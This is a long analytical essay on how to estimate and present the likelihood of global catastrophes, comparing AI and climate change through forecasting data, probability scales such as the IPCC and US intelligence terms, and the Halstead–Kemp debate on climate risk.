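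Nuclear war and engineered biology, like AI, each had a 9.6% chance of reaching the lowest threshold. Engineered biology was more likely than nuclear war to reach the 95% threshold (0.86% against 0.38%) but less likely to cause extinction (0.22% against 0.30%). The order reversed because Grilo assumed that a nuclear war would always damage infrastructure, the climate or both, leaving survivors worse off, and that a pandemic would damage neither.

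Beckstead's argument would greatly narrow the gap between AI and climate change, but on Grilo's forecasts AI would still rank higher. Suppose civilisation never recovered from one in ten of the catastrophes that killed between 10% and 95% of people, or from any that killed more. Grilo's figures would then give about a 7.4% chance of permanent loss from AI and 0.17% from climate change. AI would be about 43 times as likely as climate change to cause such a loss, whereas it is 450 times as likely to kill 95% of people.

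The forecasts also have problems. Grilo calculated the extinction risk from all causes directly, using separate questions that did not mention a cause, and got 1.77%. That is lower than the 2.84% for AI alone, even though the total risk must be at least as high as the risk from AI. Different people answer different Metaculus questions, and their answers don't have to be consistent. One participant joked that the best strategy on extinction was to forecast the lowest possible number, because nobody would be around to collect the points for predicting it correctly. Another replied that almost no current forecaster will be alive in 2100 anyway, so there is little to gain from forecasting low.

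A second set of estimates is weighted by each forecaster's past accuracy. In June 2022, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gave AI a 3.06% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 1.56% chance of causing near-extinction, compared with 0.51% and 0.01% for climate change or geoengineering. The updated version reports that by September 2023 both AI figures had roughly doubled and both climate figures rounded down to 0.00%.

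More recent forecasts, which do not use those weights, put the two causes closer together. In August 2025, the forecast chance of a 10% population loss was 35%. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, AI's share of that risk was 25% in June 2026, and the share for climate change or geoengineering was 10% in March 2025, with a range from 2% to 33%. Multiplying each share by 35% gives about 9% for AI and 3.5% for climate, which makes AI two and a half times as likely. But in November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 30% chance of reaching a 95% loss, and a climate disaster still a 1% chance. At that threshold, AI is 75 times as likely, at 2.6% against 0.035%. The ratios are rough because the forecasts come from different months.

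*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* criticizes Metaculus forecasts for seeming to contradict each other, with a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100 beside an implied 12.16% chance of a 95% population loss. A 95% loss would still leave about 400 million people, so the different thresholds could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. In October 2025, the page for *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) also showed a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. Applied to the 12.16%, that would give an extinction risk of about 2.7%, nine times the 0.3% forecast.

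### By when

The period matters because risks build up at different speeds. Superforecasters in the XPT gave these median chances of an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

Nuclear war is fifty times as likely as AI in the first column and less than twice as likely in the last.

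People who combine estimates for different periods often assume that the risk is the same every year. A probability p over N years then becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(n/N) over n years. Grilo used this method to convert the 2008 Oxford survey's estimates from 91 years to 78, which lowered the AI figure from 5% to 4.3%. The assumption is reasonable for asteroids but suits AI badly, because the participants were worried about superintelligent AI, which did not exist in the years Grilo removed. Those years carried little of the risk, so removing them should hardly have lowered the figure.

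An author also has to say what must happen before the deadline. Grilo counted an extinction after 2100 if the catastrophe that led to it began this century. Requiring the extinction itself to happen by 2100 would lower the climate estimate in particular, since warming could continue to do damage for hundreds of years.

A longer period can also reduce disagreement between raters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that two groups with opposing views on AI risk disagreed less when they considered the next thousand years and a broader range of severe harms.

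### When rows overlap

*Existential risk factor* defines its subject as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. War between great powers is one example. Ord guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if people knew that no such war would happen. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is more than 1%, well above the 0.1% he listed for nuclear war. But adding great-power war as another row would be a mistake, because much of its harm would come through dangers already on the list, such as engineered pandemics and AI.

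Climate change is both a direct danger and a risk factor. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, suggests something like a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that climate change causes extinction by itself, and something like 1 in 10,000 for its contribution to other existential risks. Including indirect harm would raise the probability in the climate row about a hundredfold. How much to include is open to dispute. One reader of *Assessing climate change's contribution to global catastrophic risk* doubted that warming could cause a catastrophe through food shortages, because the predicted losses, up to about 20% for major crops at 5 degrees of warming, were smaller than most forecasts of yield gains by 2050.

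Open Philanthropy's 2015 sheet had overlaps of this kind. The worst scenario in its food-security row was a global collapse of agriculture caused by extreme climate change, a large volcanic eruption or a nuclear winter, and each of those causes had its own row.

This example shows how overlaps affect a total. Imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of the next century, 20 of which contain one catastrophe each. AI causes five of the catastrophes, and nuclear wars unconnected with the climate account for eight. In another four versions, warming leads to shortages that start a nuclear war, and in the last three it causes a famine without a war. Without warming, the famines and three of those four wars would not happen, but the fourth war would start for another reason.

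| Row | Catastrophes it plays any part in | Counted by final cause | Counted by first cause | Catastrophes avoided without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Climate change | 7 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 12 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Sum | 24 | 20 | 20 | 23 |

If each row counts every catastrophe in which its danger plays any part, four wars appear in two rows. Adding the rows then gives a risk of 2.4%, when the true figure is 2%. A separate row for food shortages would count the three famines and those four wars once more, raising the total to 3.1%.

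One remedy is to assign each catastrophe to a single cause. The rows then add up correctly, but the author has to state the rule, because it can decide the ranking. Here AI ranks above climate change if the final cause counts, and below it if the first cause counts. Metaculus uses such a rule for AI in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, which covers only a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". People could still disagree about whether that includes a pandemic whose makers used AI to design the virus. Metaculus forecasts for seven causes once added up to 132%. Some of the excess may be legitimate, since more than one catastrophe could happen before 2100, but some probably comes from different people answering each question.

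The other remedy is to estimate the total risk twice, once with the danger and once without it. *Existential Risk is a single category* argues for this approach using the example of a nuclear war that partly destroys civilisation, after which extremists release an engineered virus. The essay argues that asking which of the two was the cause is pointless, since what matters is how much each adds to the total. In the table above, the total falls from 20 to 14 without climate change, so climate change adds six catastrophes, or 0.6%.

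These differences are useful to a donor who wants to know what removing a danger would achieve, but adding them up counts some harms twice. In the example they come to 23 because removing either warming or nuclear weapons would prevent three of the wars. They are also harder to estimate, because the rater has to imagine a world without the danger and trace all the consequences. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a policy that cut emissions but slowed economic growth. It might leave societies less able to cope with other losses, so that total risk rose even as the climate row improved.

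## Choosing words or numbers for likelihood

Once a row has a definite event, threshold and date, the rater must state the event's likelihood in words or numbers. Open Philanthropy's staff mostly chose words. In five rows of the March 2015 sheet they added a percentage, as in "Relatively likely (>20%)", but only for the less extreme scenarios, which they thought fairly probable. They used only words for the worst scenarios.

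### Why raters prefer words

Most people would rather express uncertainty in words because words seem more natural to them than figures. Ho, Budescu and colleagues give two further reasons in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. A figure can suggest precision the rater doesn't have, and it can expose the rater's mistakes. When lawyers explain "reasonable doubt", they tend to use another vague phrase such as "firmly convinced", partly because a figure such as 90% might make people more accountable for their judgements.

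The worry about false precision is reasonable for AI, because a cell that read "7%" would look like a measurement when it could only be somebody's judgement. But a rater can deal with this by giving a range or an order of magnitude. The wish to avoid being proved wrong is harder to defend, because nobody can check "plausible" against events. The staff's entry will look right whether or not a misaligned AI has caused a disaster by 2115.

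Readers also assign their own numbers to phrases about likelihood. In 1951, as Minton recounts, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent discovered that people had read his office's warning of a "serious possibility" of a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia as anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes a recent online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put percentages on common phrases. Their answers for "realistic possibility" ranged from 10% to near certainty, according to More or Less' *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), a radio programme about the quiz. Britain's Defence Intelligence uses the same phrase to mean 25% to 50%.

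"Plausible" is at least as vague. One reader could take it to mean 1% and another 30%, and neither would be misusing the word. A grant that removed a tenth of the risk would look thirty times as valuable to the second reader, a much wider gap than the ninefold range that Ord's caption allows.

People who object to using numbers for likelihood can get used to them. *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, describes a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts wrote a score out of ten beside each phrase, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Some members objected at first that readers would think the numbers came from a scientific calculation. They got used to the practice, and the analyst who ran the trial thought it made people pay more attention to the judgements. American defence intelligence had already experimented with percentages in two of its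 main report series in January 1976, according to an article from the CIA.

Open Philanthropy has faced criticism for publishing too few numbers. The forum post *Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?* points out that the funder had spent $828 million on these risks without publishing a detailed numerical model of them. A rough numerical range in each cell of the 2015 sheet would have taken much less work than a detailed model and would still have helped readers.

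### Three judgements in one cell

The staff's entry for the worst climate scenario, "Highly uncertain, somewhat conjunctive, but plausible", combines three judgements. "Highly uncertain" refers to how much the staff knew about the scenario, "somewhat conjunctive" means that several things must happen for it to occur, and "plausible" refers to how likely it is.

Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads will put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%, and ten more tosses will hardly change that estimate. Someone with a badly bent coin that nobody has tossed may also say 50%, but ten tosses could change that estimate a lot. Both give the same likelihood, but the first person has much more confidence in it. "Highly uncertain" describes the second person's low confidence, and it could apply just as well to a risk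 of 1 in 10,000.

On the 2015 sheet, the staff rated the likelihood of the worst scenario in twelve rows. Nine of those entries begin with "Highly uncertain", so the phrase does little to separate one risk from another. To rank those rows, a reader has to rely mainly on whether the staff wrote "somewhat plausible", "plausible" or "quite plausible". "Quite" is a particularly bad choice because Americans usually mean "very" by it, while British people often mean "fairly".

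Words about uncertainty can also change what readers decide to do. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers described a medical treatment's effectiveness as either "some possibility" or "quite uncertain". Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment under the first description, although a control group had given both phrases the same numerical probability. A rater who writes "highly uncertain" to acknowledge limited evidence may therefore lead readers to take the danger less seriously.

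A table can avoid most of this confusion by using separate columns for likelihood, confidence and structure. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts already separate likelihood from confidence.

### The official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors seven standard terms for likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines them by ranges of probability. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, also gives American intelligence analysts seven terms.

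| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

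The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 5% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The US intelligence ranges share only their endpoints. A reader who knows one scale can easily misread the other. Ho and colleagues found that British and American intelligence assigned different ranges to every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 15% to 20% in Britain and 20% to 45% in the United States. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote "Very likely (>50%)", a much lower threshold than any of these organisations use.

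IPCC authors rate confidence separately from likelihood, in five steps from "very low" to "very high". They base the rating on how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much agreement there is within the evidence and among experts (low, medium or high). Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to treat confidence as a probability. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, as people do when they say 50% because they have no idea.

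The guidance normally reserves likelihood terms for findings with high or very high confidence. For poorly understood processes, authors should describe only the evidence and the agreement. Under a strict reading, the AI row might contain "limited evidence, low agreement" and no likelihood. That is sensible in a scientific assessment, whose authors can decline to give one. A funder still has to divide its money, so it needs a likelihood even when its confidence is low, with the low confidence stated next to it.

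American analysts follow a stricter rule. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. The phrase "highly uncertain but plausible" is close to what the rule is meant to prevent. A paper from the National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among documents that use confidence language without explaining it.

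Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the panel's two scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between them remained unclear. A table of catastrophic risks may work better with plain column headings such as "How likely?" and "How good is the evidence?" than with official terms.

The IPCC guidance also advises authors to consider rating cause and effect separately when one finding depends on another. In the climate row, that would mean rating the chance of disastrous warming and then the chance that such warming leads to war.

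### How readers understand the terms

Psychologists have tested whether official definitions help. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey of 25 samples in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. One group could look up the terms in the IPCC's table, while the other saw the range beside the term every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

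In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than their official meanings. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought people's answers closer to the official meaning, narrowed the spread of answers, and made interpretations more similar across languages.

This pull towards 50% matters more for catastrophic risks than for most climate findings. In an ordinary IPCC report, readers underestimate the likely outcomes and overestimate the unlikely ones. Almost every likelihood in a table of catastrophic risks is far below 50%, so most of readers' errors would be overestimates.

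Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found that people's interpretations of likelihood terms varied with their ideology and their views on climate change, but that the benefit of adding numbers did not depend on either. This is a good reason to use numbers in the climate row, where many readers will already have strong opinions.

In 2019, Wintle and colleagues published a similar experiment with 924 participants and the American intelligence scale. The statements came from real intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's writer meant, and the researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is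 5% to 20%. If someone took it to mean 1% to 15%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of about 53%.

| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| The phrase alone (control group) | 32% |
| A link to the full table | 39% |
| The range when they hovered over the phrase | 40% |
| The range in brackets beside the phrase | 66% |

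The 66% is an average overlap, so it does not mean that two-thirds of people understood the phrase correctly. By a simpler measure, 82% of best estimates fell inside the official range with brackets, compared with 59% without brackets. The link helped little, partly because fewer than half of the people who had it opened the table. If a funder defines "plausible" on a separate sheet, many readers will probably miss the definition, so it is better to put the range in the same cell as the word.

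Another possible remedy is to redefine the words to fit what people already think they mean. Ho and colleagues did this for the IPCC's terms using American participants' answers, then tested the new ranges on people in Britain and Australia. About 40% of best estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the official ones. But "very unlikely" then covered 0% to 15%. That range might suit a climate report, but it would put nearly every row in a table of catastrophes in the same category.

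People also read a higher probability into the same phrase when it refers to a more severe event. *Communicating Environmental Risks* reports three studies that found this effect, using scenarios about climate change, nanotechnology and nuclear materials. The 2015 sheet uses the same phrase for the failure of antibiotics and for misaligned AI, and readers may well see a higher chance in the AI row because the outcome is worse. Numbers don't remove this effect completely, since people also judge the same numerical probability as larger when the hazard could be catastrophic.

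It even matters whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening or not happening. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants, comparing "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small probability". In one experiment with 301 people in Britain, both wordings suggested similar chances, about 19% and 15%. Their other effects differed widely:

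| | "Unlikely" | "There is a small probability" |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason why the event would not happen | 91% | 43% |
| Thought the scientist speaking disagreed with colleagues | 53% | 26% |
| Applied the phrase to an outcome outside the range of the projections | 61% | 21% |

In another experiment, a numerical range of 10% to 33% directed attention to the event happening, as "a small probability" did. The wording made no measurable difference to how concerned people felt, so "unlikely" does not always make readers complacent. But Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which fewer people evacuated when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability".

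Open Philanthropy's staff called the worst AI and climate scenarios "plausible" and the worst volcanic eruption "very unlikely" in the same column. "Plausible" draws readers' attention to reasons why something might happen, while "very unlikely" draws it to reasons why it might not. The staff surely thought the eruption was less likely, but the wording may make the difference look larger than they intended.

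### Why the usual scales do not go low enough

The official terms would be of little use for these risks even if every reader understood them. The IPCC would call both a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in a million chance "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is 5,000 times the second. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for either. On Ord's list, climate change (1 in 1,000) and stellar explosions (1 in a billion) would get the same IPCC term.

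The 2015 sheet shows how badly a borrowed scale could mislead readers. The staff called an impact by an asteroid more than a kilometre wide "very unlikely" over 100 years, although Berger had put the remaining chance of a potentially catastrophic impact at about 1 in 100,000 per century. An American analyst would use "very unlikely" for a chance of at least 1 in 20, which is at least 5,000 times higher.

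Britain's National Risk Register comes closer to what is needed. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* uses five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Most of the boundaries are about five times the one below, so the scale separates small risks better than equal steps would. The register also gives the range with the label. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates the likelihood of its pandemic scenario as "5–25% (4) (High)".

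The register's bottom band, for anything below 0.2%, is still too broad for a table of existential risks. For accidents and natural hazards, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* uses a period of five years. If a risk stayed constant, 0.2% over five years would come to about 4% over a century. All the dangers on Ord's list except AI fall below that, so they would share the bottom band. The register is meant to help Britain prepare for emergencies, which gives little reason to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance per century from a 1 in a million chance.

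### A scale based on orders of magnitude

A better scale for these risks has one band for each power of ten. Band 1 is centred on 1 in 10, band 2 on 1 in 100 and band 3 on 1 in 1,000, so the band number is the number of zeros. For a probability p, the band is −log₁₀(p), rounded to the nearest whole number. A chance of 1 in 400 gives 2.6 and belongs in band 3. Each band extends about a factor of three either side of its centre, the same error that Ord allowed for.

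The examples below concern different events, so they illustrate the bands and do not rank the risks.

| Band | Range | Example | IPCC term for the example | US term for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 30% | Metaculus, 10% population loss from any cause: 35% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 1 | 3% to 30% | Ord, AI: 10% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 2 | 0.3% to 3% | Berger, minimum for AI: 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | Almost no chance |
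| 3 | 0.03% to 0.3% | Ord, climate change: 0.1% | Exceptionally unlikely | None |
| 4 | 0.003% to 0.03% | Ord, natural pandemics: 0.01% | Exceptionally unlikely | None |
| 5 | 0.0003% to 0.003% | Berger, asteroids: 0.001% | Exceptionally unlikely | None |

The bands continue downwards in the same way, and stellar explosions, at 1 in a billion, are in band 9. A rater who can't choose one band can give two or three. The cell should contain the range as well as the band number, because the experiments suggest that many readers won't look up a key.

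Any scale with bands will put some nearly equal estimates in different bands. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics falls just inside band 1, along with AI, whereas 1 in 35 would fall in band 2. The bands are also too coarse at the top, where 5% and 25% share a band but might lead a funder to quite different decisions. For chances above a few per cent, an ordinary percentage range is better.

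The phrases for AI and climate change on the 2015 sheet can serve as an illustration. The staff never translated them into numbers, and the nearest thing to a guide is Berger's 2014 guess of at least 1% for AI, biosecurity and geoengineering. The climate row was not part of that guess, but it has the same phrase as the geoengineering row. A possible re-rating is:

| | AI: an extremely powerful agent with misaligned values | Climate change: war or other major instability after disastrous warming |
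|---|---|---|
| Original phrase | "Highly uncertain but plausible" | "Highly uncertain, somewhat conjunctive, but plausible" |
| Likelihood over 100 years | Band 1 or 2 (0.3% to 30%) | Band 2 or 3 (0.03% to 3%) |
| Confidence | Low | Low |
| Structure | Staff gave no flag | Disastrous warming must happen and then lead to war or major instability |

The climate scenario is one band lower because the staff flagged it as conjunctive, which makes it less likely by Karnofsky's rule. In the original phrase, it is unclear whether "plausible" already allowed for this or whether readers should lower the likelihood themselves. In the new version, the likelihood must already include this adjustment, and the structure column only explains where the figure came from. Otherwise, readers may make the same adjustment again.

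Another rater could reasonably put the climate scenario in band 1 if they count even a regional war as "major instability". Their estimate would then differ from the table's by a factor of ten or more, and they could argue about what the row should cover. With the original wording, both raters could have agreed on "plausible" without noticing that they disagreed.

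## What evidence stands behind a climate rating and an AI rating

Open Philanthropy's staff began their entries for both the worst climate scenario and the worst AI scenario with "Highly uncertain". They may well have felt equally unsure about both, but each scenario has several steps, and the evidence is good for some and almost absent for others. In the climate scenario, people emit greenhouse gases, the planet warms, the warming damages crops and economies, and the damage leads to war, famine or collapse. In the AI scenario, developers build extremely powerful systems, at least one has goals that conflict with human ones, and nobody manages to stop it.

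| Step | Main evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate: emissions | Yearly measurements | Future policy and technology |
| Climate: warming | Temperature records and tested physical models | The chance of extreme warming |
| Climate: damage to crops, health and incomes | Models, mostly of moderate warming | Tipping points, and few studies of 3°C or more |
| Climate: war, famine or collapse | The history of earlier societies, research on civil wars | No modern case on this scale |
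| AI: extremely powerful systems | Test results and the recent pace of progress | Whether the pace will last |
| AI: conflicting goals | Arguments, tests and incidents | Whether more powerful systems would behave the same way |
| AI: catastrophe | Arguments and expert forecasts | No past case |

### Emissions and warming

In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, give or take 5.5 billion, according to the latest Emissions Gap Report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the summary. The margin of error, about 9%, is too wide to confirm the slight fall from 2024 that the provisional figures suggest. The longer trend is clearer, and Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016.

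Scientists can also estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. Five more years of emissions at the current rate would add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. Nobody has a similar way to estimate how much danger each improvement in AI adds.

On current policies, UNEP projects warming of up to 2.8°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the projection was 3 to 3.5°C, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). That progress has stalled. National commitments would now lead to 2.6°C of warming, compared with 2.3 to 2.5°C a year earlier, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). In the best case, where governments meet all their pledges and net-zero targets, projected warming has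 risen from 1.9°C to 2.1°C. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, mainly blames policy reversals in the United States.

The 2.8°C figure is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, not the most likely outcome. This leaves about a one in three chance of more warming, including a 10% chance of more than 3.4°C, and temperatures would keep rising after 2100 (Jendrischik, *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, 2026). Another UNEP report, published seven weeks earlier, put warming on current policies at 2.6°C, according to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’: UN* (2026). The 2.6°C may be a middle estimate, because a simple curve through the October figures of 2.8°C and 3.4°C has its midpoint at about 2.5°C.

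Those two figures say little about extreme warming, since differently shaped curves can pass through both of them. This table compares a symmetrical bell curve with one that stretches further on the hot side (a lognormal curve):

| Warming by 2100 | Symmetrical curve | Stretched curve |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3°C | 24% | 24% |
| Above 4°C | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Above 5°C | 0.016% | 0.13% |
| Above 6°C | 0.00002% | 0.007% |

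The curves agree closely up to 4°C, but at 6°C the second curve's probability is about 300 times the first's. A rater who thinks only 6°C would be catastrophic therefore has to choose a curve, and the published projections don't show which is right.

A curve stretched toward high values is probably the better guide to climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) note that sensitivity is more likely to be very high than very low. The best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and they cite an 18% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. That 18% looks high, because "likely" on the IPCC's scale leaves at most a 34% chance of a value outside the range, and more than half of that would have to lie above 4.5°C.

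### From warming to catastrophe

To rate the climate row, someone also has to estimate the chance of catastrophe, here meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity, at each level of warming. In the table below, the chances of warming come from the two curves, but the numbers in the third column are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Warming by 2100 | Chance of this warming | Chance that it leads to catastrophe | Contribution to the total |
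|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3°C | 76% | 0.1% | 0.076% |
| 3 to 4°C | 22% | 1% | 0.22% |
| Above 4°C | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| All levels | 100% | | about 0.5% |

Warming above 4°C has only a 2% chance but contributes about 40% of the risk, which is why researchers worry about the tail. Doubling that chance to 4%, with the extra 2 percentage points taken from the coolest band, would raise the total only from about 0.5% to about 0.7%. If every figure in the third column were ten times too high, the corrected total would be 0.05%. The total therefore depends more on the third column, which has by far the weakest evidence.

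### Halstead's case that the risk is small

John Halstead, who researched climate change for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, concluded in 2022 that warming is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction directly. He built several models of the direct risk and struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000 over all time, not just this century.

Part of Halstead's case concerns how much fossil fuel is left to burn. Estimates of the recoverable carbon range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes, though some researchers had assumed that fossil fuels still held 5 or even 10 trillion. If people burned all the recoverable carbon, warming would most likely reach 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. Halstead thought burning that much was implausible, since it would take big advances in coal mining and a sharp slowdown in clean energy.

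He also argued that burning all the recoverable fuel could not start a runaway greenhouse effect, in which feedbacks heat the planet until nothing can live on it. Models suggest this would need a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million, compared with about 415 when he wrote, and he thought the remaining fuel could not raise it that far. Life has also survived several periods when the Earth was more than 17°C hotter.

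Halstead relied on economic models to assess the warming he expected, which was about 2.7°C with roughly a 5% chance of 4°C. Models that add up the damage to farming, health, energy and other areas put the cost of 4°C at around 5% of world output. Most projections also show average incomes rising by several hundred per cent this century. If an average income of 100 today would have grown to 400 by 2100 without climate change, a 5% loss would reduce it to 380, which is still much higher than today. Halstead stressed that the losses would fall mostly on poor countries, and that some people there could end up worse off than they are now.

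The models leave out war, so he estimated that risk separately. The path he found most plausible runs from failed harvests to civil war and then to war between states. He could see climate change contributing to a conflict between India and Pakistan, or India and China, but not doing much to cause a war between the United States and Russia or China. His best guess for the indirect risk of an existential catastrophe was about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's estimate for climate change.

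Halstead was less confident here than about the direct risk. Most research on climate and conflict deals with civil wars, which can involve as few as 25 deaths, and very little covers wars between major powers. He gave a number anyway so that critics could see which assumption they disagreed with.

### What Kemp and colleagues dispute

Kemp and colleagues think researchers have neglected the worst cases. They define extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, which has about a one in four chance according to the curves above. They report that such warming is understudied relative to its likelihood. In a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate change, only 189 (9%) included a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of wider crises such as famine, migration and war.

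Some researchers argue that climate change could lead to catastrophe even if no single disaster is large enough to cause it. A crop failure might raise food prices, the higher prices might bring down a weak government, and the resulting war might cut off food exports to other countries. If emissions and population follow a medium-high path, around 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by about 2070, compared with about 30 million today. Many of the places that would become this hot already have fragile governments. Warming could also leave survivors of another disaster, such as a nuclear war, less able to recover.

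The two sides' claims about food mostly describe different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four top maize-producing regions, in which the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Halstead cites projections in which people on average eat more than they do now, even at 4°C, because farming keeps improving. A world with higher average harvests could still have more bad years. But losing a tenth of the maize crop would be far less severe than losing a tenth of humanity, and the maize study doesn't show how one would lead to the other.

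Halstead and Kemp et al. disagree more directly about emissions. Both mention simulations in which a very high concentration of carbon dioxide breaks up low-lying clouds and adds about 8°C of warming. Halstead accepted that this could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people, but he put the threshold at 1,200 parts per million and found it hard to think of a plausible way to reach it. Kemp et al. wrote that the world could approach such levels by the end of the century. The slower growth in emissions since then supports Halstead's view, though emissions have still not clearly begun to fall.

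Kemp and colleagues also read the geological record differently from Halstead. They say that climate change played a role in all five mass extinctions and that carbon is now entering the atmosphere at a geologically unprecedented rate. Halstead, replying to this kind of argument, says that hot periods and rapid warming have not coincided with ecological disaster in the last 145 million years. He discusses the theory that the earlier disasters depended on conditions that no longer exist. The speed of the current change makes both comparisons less reliable.

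Much of the rest of the dispute comes from different thresholds. Halstead's figures are for extinction and existential catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of 25% of the population together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, with a separate category for a 10% loss. A person could consistently estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction and a 1 in 100 chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

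Kemp and colleagues give no probability for collapse, so a rater can't take a likelihood from their paper, though it does give a reason to use a wide range. They write that large uncertainties are a reason "to prioritize rather than neglect" dangerous surprises. This is sensible advice about research, but it isn't evidence that the surprises are probable.

### Can economic models show that collapse is unlikely?

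Halstead had this argument with critics online before his report came out. One of them, who had long experience modelling nonlinear systems, objected that the economic models leave out war and mass migration, which would almost certainly play a part in any global collapse. A model cannot estimate the likelihood of something it excludes. The critic argued only that the models could not show collapse to be unlikely, and did not claim that it was likely.

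Someone else replied that if warming sets off a chain of disasters that brings down governments, it presumably does so by first making food, water or energy much scarcer. The models do cover food, water and energy, and they project small effects. If they projected that food production would halve, nobody should trust their projections of what came next, because society would work completely differently. But as long as the first effects are small, the later disasters should be unlikely.

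The critic answered that the effects might look small only because the models omit the feedbacks that would make them large. Halstead concedes part of this in the report, acknowledging that even the best models of this kind leave out tipping points and don't explicitly model effects on economic growth. Other models, which estimate the effect of temperature on the whole economy at once, put the damage from 4°C of warming at about 25% of output. Halstead distrusted their statistical assumptions, but even a loss that size would leave average incomes higher than today's if growth continued as expected.

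The reply seems right about gradual damage, since it would take a very large error for a 5% loss to conceal a worldwide famine. The reply is weaker on war, because a dispute over a river or a sudden wave of refugees could start one even without a famine and while world output was still growing. One critic mentioned estimates of between 25 million and 1 billion people displaced by climate change. The models therefore give fairly good grounds for a low estimate of the risk of direct collapse, but hardly any for an estimate of the risk of war.

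In another exchange, Halstead pointed out that living standards rose greatly while the world warmed by nearly a degree after 1980, and asked how another two degrees could destroy civilisation. A critic replied that living standards had also risen during fifty years of progress in AI, which nobody in the discussion took as proof that advanced AI was safe. Halstead accepted the point. A rater who rejects this argument for one risk therefore can't rely on it for the other.

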